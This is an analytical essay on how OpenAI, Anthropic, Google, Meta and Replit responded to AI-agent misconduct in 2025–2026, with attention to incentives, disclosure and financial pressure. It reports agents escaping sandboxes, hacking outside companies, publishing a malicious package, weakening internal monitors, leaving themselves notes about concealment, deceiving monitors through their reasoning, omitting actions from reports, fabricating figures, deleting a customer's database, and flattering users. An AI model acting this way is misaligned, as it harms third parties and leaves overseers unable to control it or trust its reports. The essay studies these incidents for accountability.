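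Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small when many agents work at once. Suppose 20% of agents would compromise something without the production setup and 0.2% with it. Among 1,200 agents, the expected number falls from 240 to 2.4, but if the agents act independently, there is still a 91% chance that at least one compromises something (1 − 0.998^1,200). In July, one success could help hundreds of other agents, because the agents shared credentials and techniques on the message board.

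Adding OpenAI's automatic reviewer as a second layer would reduce the risk further. OpenAI ran the reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. If it missed one action in ten, and its misses were unrelated to those of the prompt, the 2.4 compromises would fall to about 0.24. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because an agent that has reasoned its way around an instruction may also have a convincing explanation for the reviewer.

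### What turned up afterwards

Much of what OpenAI disclosed after August had happened earlier, so it is better evidence of how well detection worked than of whether the repairs did. In the clearest example, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 family was building a prototype cryptocurrency trading application and couldn't get the free test tokens it needed. It found some in a stranger's wallet and used them. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* reports that the model first considered whether this was ethical, and went ahead because the tokens had no real value and the wallet seemed abandoned. The model left all of this out of its final report. OpenAI found the case 91 days later, on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to old records.

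Most of the six incidents that OpenAI published in September also came from a backlog. Forlini describes two in which models wrote notes to themselves during training. A version of Astra left notes 27 times telling its future self to ignore its usual constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient. OpenAI also found many notes in which GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself advice about concealment, such as "Be transparent only if asked".

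In another case, a model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for a California county's earnings figures, still couldn't find them, and invented the figures. Another of the six was the fabricated source described earlier, and OpenAI's earliest example of that behaviour dates from October 2025. In the remaining two, agents swapped messages through the internal software store or uploaded files to public websites for other agents to read.

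The July breach had looked exceptional because nobody had yet searched the rest of the records. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which its agents hacked into or interfered with US government websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) dates such incidents to the summer, but the public learned of them only in late September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

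Incidents after the August repairs are a better test of them. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, paused training again and set teams of its own agents to attack its defences. These agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they should not have been able to reach. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

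That is a modest claim, but the exercise was useful because OpenAI found and repaired the weaknesses before an uncontrolled agent found them. METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

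In October, two agents doing internal coding work weakened parts of the system OpenAI uses to detect misconduct, and the company admitted it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

### A fault that may have come from a fix

The report of 18 November describes a problem that safety training may have caused. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, the agent wrote the scripts to secretly copy outgoing email on 17 October, during a training run with an internal research model. Its task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities. When the record of its work grew too long, the agent replaced it with a summary, as agents routinely do. The summary was accurate, but the agent then began looking for a script about vehicle costs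 that nobody had mentioned.

The agent then prepared a tool that would add a hidden recipient to an email about those costs, and in its reasoning it called the recipient "attacker". It looked up its original instructions and found that they had nothing to do with email, but it attributed the mismatch to a quirk of the test environment and continued. It never ran the scripts or delivered the document. OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case, and the company found eight similar ones in the same training run.

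OpenAI suspects that its training against prompt injection caused the behaviour, though Hindustan Times quotes the company as saying it is "uncertain". One plausible mechanism is that the model saw so many planted instructions in training that it began to write its own and then follow them. OpenAI removed one such dataset, but models trained without it had behaved similarly, so it can't be the only cause. Anthropic has also described Claude Opus 5.5 spontaneously producing its own prompt injections, but OpenAI sees no proof of a shared cause.

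If the suspicion is right, a developer can't assume that each fix is a permanent gain, because training against one kind of misconduct may create another that existing tests don't cover. The developer would then have to discover, explain and correct the new misconduct without undoing the first fix. The known cases are few, and none did any damage. But a month later the company still didn't know why they had happened, even though it had the complete record of the agent's reasoning to examine.

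The evidence on OpenAI's ability to stop harmful behaviour is therefore mixed. It can contain behaviour it already understands, sometimes very cheaply, and its later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's comparison of developers. Yet new kinds of failure kept appearing after some of the most expensive safety work in the industry. A lack of will is a poor explanation for those failures, since by then OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid another embarrassment.

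### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

OpenAI accepted several losses between July and October, which can show that a company is willing to fix a problem, but it also kept releasing models.

| Period | What OpenAI gave up | What it kept or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July | Use of the main research model behind the breach, which it quarantined | Its commercial products |
| August | Two weeks of RL on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
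| September | 11 days of RL and internal use of its frontier models, and the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing to a limited group of customers on 3 September |
| October and November | No further pause that it has announced | Frontier training from 1 October, GPT-6.1 Sol on public release, and work on a new hacking model |

The August pause was directly connected to harmful behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In the same remarks, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he said OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power into alignment research and monitoring. Slowing down for this reason is a stronger sign of restraint than delaying a model because criminals might misuse it.

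OpenAI had also withdrawn the long-running model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub, although its own staff were using it. An employee who posts as "roon", quoted in another issue of thezvi, called it a "well loved system" and said that taking it down for testing had slowed the company's work. The withdrawal affected OpenAI's research rather than its sales, but slower research may hurt a company more than lost sales when it is racing other developers.

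The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a third of the 72 days between OpenAI's first disclosure and the restart on 1 October. They differed in scope, so the total overstates how much work stopped. Even so, it is close to a month, and in Gan's model a racing company won't accept a month's delay alone unless the cumulative risk falls by 8.3 percentage points. Either OpenAI saw a large danger, or the delays hurt it less than they would in Gan's model. The second is quite possible, because the company could continue other research and sell its existing models during both pauses.

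Cancelling a product is harder to dismiss. OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Engadget, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, customers had already seen the fault. But nobody outside the company could have known how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, so OpenAI could have released it and hoped that customers wouldn't notice.

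However, the decision didn't separate safe models from unsafe ones, because the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which were both already available to the public. Evidently, OpenAI had either judged some amount of this behaviour acceptable or not found it before release. It has not published a rate of deception above which it would withhold a model, so outsiders can't tell how close the released models came to being withheld.

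OpenAI also continued to work on hacking ability. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI was running an unreleased model that produced 948 working ways to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account. An earlier system had found just over two dozen in June, though the two efforts may have differed in scale. OpenAI uses the results defensively, to write patches. But an agent that exceeds its permissions can do more damage if it is better at breaking into computers, and this ability was growing while OpenAI was still looking for the causes of the misconduct.

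### Restraint before and after exposure

On a favourable reading, OpenAI behaved much as a responsible company should. It stopped valuable work twice, cancelled a major launch and disclosed faults that no outsider would have found. It reported the email case even though the agent never sent a message, and the wallet case even though the owner may never have noticed that the test tokens were missing. By late November it had published more than two dozen reports in its public series on misalignment.

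The timing of OpenAI's actions supports an unfavourable reading. Before the breach became public, staff had seen the message board in May, traced an alarm to it in June and let the test continue. After the outage in July, the company repaired the system and restarted in about two days. Axios concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The two-week pause, the wider monitoring and the new authority to stop a run all came after the breach was in the news.

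The comparison isn't quite fair, because publicity wasn't the only thing that had changed. In early July the leaders in charge thought an internal server was broken. By late July they knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A well-meaning company would also respond more strongly to that than to a broken server. But the leaders knew so little in early July partly because OpenAI hadn't clearly required its staff to report signs of trouble or used its monitors in the tests. Those were choices about where to put effort, and one would expect them from a company that would not yet suffer much from a failure.

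OpenAI's record on disclosure fits the unfavourable reading better. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, in the first days after the breach, executives at AI companies demanded more information and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The August technical report largely answers that complaint by describing OpenAI's own mistakes.

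The German wiki case is more damaging. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It kept that promise within two weeks. OpenAI also conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", but the framework is voluntary, so it can still choose not to disclose an incident.

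OpenAI has disclosed incidents more regularly since then. It published the October monitoring cases within 17 days and the email case after 32 days, both before outsiders had exposed them. But publishing such reports is a much smaller burden than a pause, and silence had also become riskier once journalists and official inquiries were asking for information.

OpenAI's pause in frontier training in September is the best evidence that it showed restraint without first being exposed. The restart date implies that the 11-day pause began about 20 September, some days before the press reported it. The incident that led to it was limited, and OpenAI says it had contained it. The company stopped for longer than in early July, when it restarted its tests within two days of finding that agents controlled an internal server, even though the September breach seems to have been smaller.

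OpenAI's conduct had really changed by September. It was willing to stop expensive work before anyone outside the company forced it to, although exposure probably prompted the change and fear of another scandal may have sustained it.

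## How other cases were handled, at OpenAI in 2025 and at other companies

Five other cases help show whether other developers also wait until a fault is exposed before they act, and whether a company acts faster when the victims are its own customers. OpenAI's record in 2026 can't answer either question. The five cases differ in who was hurt and who revealed the fault. In two of them, GPT-4o and Replit's coding agent went wrong while customers were using them. In the other three, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outsiders' systems during tests.

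### The update that users liked

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, was a chat model rather than an agent, but its case is the clearest record of a company trusting users' approval over its own testers' doubts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

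According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, a user describes a rash plan to quit a job. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone, but if the two scores count equally, the flattering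 answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

total = (1 − a) × main signal + a × user approval

If approval has a weight of 20%, the frank answer scores 0.72 and the flattering answer scores 0.58. Above 37.5%, the flattering answer scores higher, even though nobody intended to reward flattery. At 50%, for example, it scores 0.70 and the frank answer scores 0.60.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the update's sycophancy before release. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy. The release process included no test for it, even though the company had been discussing the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

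This is a problem for the market argument, which relies on customers to notice harm and object to it. Here, customers' approval helped to train the fault into the model and then to get it through review. Flattery is pleasant at the time, and its harm may appear only later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the affair followed press reports that conversations with a chatbot had sent people "spiraling". After the full release, customers' feedback did help to correct the fault, as it was among the signals that alerted OpenAI.

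OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when users liked the model. Before that, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that promise.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days Sam Altman brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. These users wanted the model they had grown used to, so they weren't exactly asking for the faulty April update back. But warmth and flattery are hard to separate, so a company that trains out flattery may lose subscribers who valued the warmth.

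### A deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a customer's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin also complained that it had invented data and misreported test results.

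He said all this in public, and within days Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit started to separate the database an agent works on from the one an application's users rely on, and Masad promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

The earlier rule about profit predicts this speed. The victim was a paying customer, he noticed at once, and the remedy was cheap. The remedy was also entirely a safeguard. Replit builds its agent on models that other companies train, so it couldn't easily have changed the underlying tendency. Separation works with any model, because an agent that ignores an instruction can then damage only a working copy. But it doesn't protect customers of other products, such as the developers who complained in 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files.

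### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests run by Irregular, a security company. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

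Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name and got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, after trying several ways to pay for a phone number it needed to register. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

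Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since two of the three organisations hadn't detected the intrusions before it contacted them, as CyberScoop reported. But Greg Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out that the earliest of the three breaches had gone undetected for about three months. Casar (2026) saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. He also complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions.

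Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. That set included a fourth breach, from January, which the company disclosed on 9 September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

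Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It also paused higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

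Outside testers must now check that a sandbox is sealed and that the task is solvable. They must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because falsely stating that there is no internet gives the model evidence that the information it receives may be false.

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. That was part of an effort that began in April, so it can't have been a response to the July disclosures. Two other disruptive steps also came before the disclosures. In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.

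These are good examples of Anthropic spending money without a scandal forcing it to, but they mostly protected things it would pay to protect anyway: its model weights, its customers' data and the quality of its training. Anthropic says the security effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A failure in those evaluations would harm strangers.

### The version that staff preferred

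Anthropic's later investigation found a decision much like OpenAI's with GPT-4o. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second version's training left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

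The choice looked more reasonable then than it does now. The tasks were early versions, and there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic has since concluded that the tasks probably didn't make the model lazy and that removing them was a mistake. It says it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

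An experiment supports that conclusion. The researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with more of the alignment tasks, then measured how far the model distorted the evidence to justify its preferred action, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The typical score was 2, compared with 4 for the released model and 6 at the midpoint. Anthropic therefore had at least part of a remedy available but left it out, because it doubted the remedy and preferred the more obliging model. This is the kind of choice we would expect from the earlier argument that customers pay for persistence, though here Anthropic made the choice for them.

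Whether the fault has gone away depends on the test. Anthropic built simulations based on the summer's incidents and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
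| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have fallen steeply. On the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and both did worse than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against reading much into small differences between models, because an AI auditor adapts each scenario to provoke misconduct. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, but Mythos 5 had wrongly said the same about the real internet.

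Mythos 5's written reasoning could also mislead one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards. The monitor would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Without the reasoning, it would have flagged about 50%. The new blocking monitor reliably catches this behaviour in the old records, though Anthropic designed it after seeing the incidents.

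### Who supplies the faulty tasks

Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the breaches. It admits that by the spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. When its monitors correctly flagged an environment, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

Developers also buy environments from outside vendors. A commentator who posts as Utah Teapot argues that the vendors ship poor products and that the laboratories share the blame, because what they ask for and pay for encourages the faults they complain about. A laboratory that wants thousands of tasks quickly can't inspect each one, so a vendor earns as much from a task with a broken grader as from one with a working grader. This puts the laboratory in the same position as a customer who can't tell whether an agent has done its work.

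The same commentator had heard that Anthropic had paused purchases because the products were so poor. This is hearsay, and Anthropic doesn't mention it in its own account. A pause would be a sensible remedy if it happened, since vendors improve their products when buyers refuse bad ones. But a lab that pauses alone gets fewer tasks while its rivals keep buying.

### Meta, Google and the same faulty test

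Irregular's configuration error also affected OpenAI, Meta and Google. These cases are unusually easy to compare because four companies faced much the same technical problem within a few weeks and had to decide what to say about it. Irregular says it notified all the affected laboratories in late July. Anthropic says neither it nor its partner knew of the open connection until Anthropic's own review found it, so OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face probably led indirectly to all the later discoveries.

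Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its own case on 4 August, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service, hours after The Information reported it. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Information also claimed that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the victim's internal environment. Meta promised a full retrospective "once we have all the facts".

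Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in public code repositories (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google had made sure the three companies knew. It thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the model did no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

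Google also emphasised that Gemini stopped each time it realised its target was real, and Google didn't consider the behaviour misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Stopping is better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat Google's judgement with caution. In July Anthropic, too, described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning as well.

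One of Anthropic's models had also stopped when it recognised a real target, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same record, it usually carried on with the attack. Gemini stopped three times out of three, which is mildly encouraging. Its restraint may be more dependable than the Anthropic model's, but Google's public statements don't establish whether it is.

Meta has since had trouble with its Muse agent outside such tests. In November, posts by Meta staff showed that the agent had taken actions nobody asked for. Employees worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). This fault differs from the break-in, but again the public didn't learn of it from a company announcement.

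### How the cases compare

The table measures the time to first action from the start of the harm, not from when the company found out.

| Case | Who was harmed | Who disclosed it | Time to first action | What the company gave up | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users | Users, then OpenAI | About two days | One update | The April update never came back, but OpenAI had known of the risk before it |
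| Replit, 2025 | A customer | The customer | Days | A refund and some engineering time | The safeguard closes this route; other companies' agents later deleted files |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Outside organisations | Anthropic | About three months for the April breach, six for January's | Hacking tests for a time, and several weeks of higher-risk RL | In simulations, less often than with Mythos 5 |
| Meta, 2026 | An outside service | The Information, then Meta | Not public | Nothing it has announced | Unknown |
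| Google, 2026 | Three outside companies | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | At least two months | Nothing it has announced | Unknown |

Much of this fits the economic predictions. Companies responded within days to faults that hurt customers, while break-ins at outside companies went unnoticed for months. Once Anthropic found the break-ins, it acted about as quickly as OpenAI and Replit had. Most of the delay came before anyone looked, and a company has less reason to look for harm when the people who suffer it aren't its customers and may not know about it. The companies also started with quick safeguards, such as a new system prompt, a separate database or a blocking monitor.

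The GPT-4o case fits the rule less well. The rule assumes that customers dislike a harm once they experience it, so better information leads to better behaviour. But OpenAI's information suggested that its customers liked the harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's conduct after 23 July is even harder to explain by profit alone. It checked whether Claude had harmed third parties, published its findings before any newspaper did, and paused part of its training. Commercial motives may have contributed, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, and silence was risky once Irregular knew of the breaches. But Google faced a similar risk and kept quiet for about seven weeks, so market pressure evidently allowed either choice. The comparison is imperfect because Google had less to disclose: Claude had taken data and credentials, while Google says that Gemini did no damage.

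Meta and Google haven't announced any pause in training comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. This could support the earlier prediction about companies that are behind in a race, but it could equally mean that they saw less to fix.

### Faults that nobody hears about

These cases came to light because a customer complained, a journalist found out or a company chose to publish. Two kinds of fault are missing from any such collection, and they bias it in opposite directions. One kind is the faults that developers find in training and quietly remove. These go unrecorded, so developers look less able to correct faults than they are. The three days of training that Anthropic discarded took place in February, but the company described them in its August account, after the breaches had given it a reason to explain itself. Every laboratory may have made many similar repairs.

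A developer that misses a fault, or finds one but doesn't disclose it, looks better on the record than it is. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*) that Anthropic found its breaches because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking by AI is. Counts of disclosed breaches, like rates that depend on monitoring, therefore make a company that searches thoroughly look worse.

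Outsiders know least about agents that developers use internally, where there is often no partner or customer to notice a problem. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether the company had told anyone. Anthropic replied in August but didn't address the question.

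## What company filings, policies and employees say about the pressure

Anthropic did not have to answer Casar's question, but it had less freedom in what it told investors. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if an S-1 contains an important falsehood or leaves out something they needed to know, so it is better evidence than a blog post of how the company sees its risks and rivals.

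The threat of a lawsuit mostly pushes companies to warn about every risk they can think of, though, because a missing warning can be expensive and an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. Anthropic's filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, and SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A sentence about what an AI model "could" do is therefore weak evidence, and contracts, figures and admissions about current conditions deserve more weight.

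### What Anthropic tells investors about its models

Most of the passages on misconduct in Anthropic's IPO filing describe what models could do. Anthropic warns that they could resist shutdown, blackmail people to stay in operation, or get into other organisations' systems against the user's intent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These risks are plausible because its models had already blackmailed people in simulations and broken into real companies during tests. Anthropic cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

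The filing's admissions about the present are more useful. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly performs its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic also states that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A company selling shares has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, because investors would like to hear that it can check its own product. The admission also fits the experiments in which models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested.

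The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that some abilities may be discovered only after release, and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Anthropic also warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These are the two costs in the earlier rule about when a company fixes a fault. Anthropic puts no figure on either, so investors can't tell which it expects to be larger.

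Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. If so, part of the harm from a careless developer's accidents falls on its competitors, however careful they are. That weakens each company's motive to prevent incidents, but it gives all of them a motive to want common rules.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic wrote the filing to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the tone suggests commercial pressure, since Anthropic advertises its caution to customers and must have expected investors to like that caution less. But tone is hard to judge, and Nolan, reading the same document, called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever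 from a company going public.

Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic concedes that the same process could pass flaws from one model to the next and produce new models faster than it can evaluate them. These passages are the filing's clearest sign of pressure, because they show that Anthropic believes it must do something to stay competitive that could also make its models harder to check.

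### Computing that it pays for either way

The filing also gives figures for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) and the Hindustan Times report these commitments.

| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX.AI | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available |
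| Google | $114.5 billion | Not reported |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Not reported |

Published totals for Anthropic's spending commitments vary. The Wall Street Journal, which saw an early draft of Anthropic's filing, counted about $450 billion of cloud agreements, most of which can't be cancelled. The amended filing of 2 November gives $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The second figure probably covers more kinds of contract, so it doesn't show that the commitments doubled in a week.

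Fixed commitments make delay expensive because the company saves nothing by using fewer chips:

cost of a delay = revenue lost − computing costs saved

Suppose a developer takes in $100 a month, spends $90 on computing, and loses $20 in revenue by delaying a model for a month. If its computing bill also falls by 20%, to $72, its profit for the month drops from $10 to $8. If the bill stays at $90, it loses $10 instead. Anthropic would waste about $100 million a day by leaving the SpaceX chips idle once the full capacity arrives.

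Anthropic also needs to keep growing. The $69.8 billion due over the next year comes to about $5.8 billion a month, and its revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, so it may well exceed these payments. But revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, and many of them can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default.

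Even with these fixed costs, Anthropic could probably survive a delay of several months, though it would threaten the company's profits and competitive position. Stopping a training run doesn't stop sales, and the company can use the freed chips to serve customers, monitor agents or do safety research. The fixed costs are hardest to cover when a delay leaves chips idle or drives customers away. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the next year's commitments almost twice, before other expenses.

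### What the share sale changed

The sale has since added to that cushion. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an offering (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A private placement with six technology companies brought in another $26 billion. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened at $111.50 the next day.

OpenAI has not followed Anthropic in going public. In early September, both companies were aiming to list soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Within two weeks, OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026 and given safety as the reason (The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026)). Associated Press' *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* confirms that OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until next year. Waiting is some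 evidence of restraint, because it means giving up a chance to raise a lot of money. But it also spares OpenAI from describing its agents' behaviour in a prospectus a few months after they attacked another company.

Shareholders in a listed Anthropic might punish it for caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says that if OpenAI released a more powerful model, analysts could decide that Anthropic was slow and "too safe". But outside shareholders can't force the company to hurry, because its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. While those arrangements last, the founders can't credibly blame outside shareholders if Anthropic skimps on safety.

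The share price can still influence them indirectly. Employees own shares, and a falling price would make it harder to recruit people and raise more money. The founders are also large shareholders, although they and other big holders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year.

### Promises with exceptions

A written promise to slow down is useful evidence because breaking or revising it attracts criticism. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models, Anthropic promised to pause. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Under the new version, Anthropic commits to a delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by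 Axios and cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

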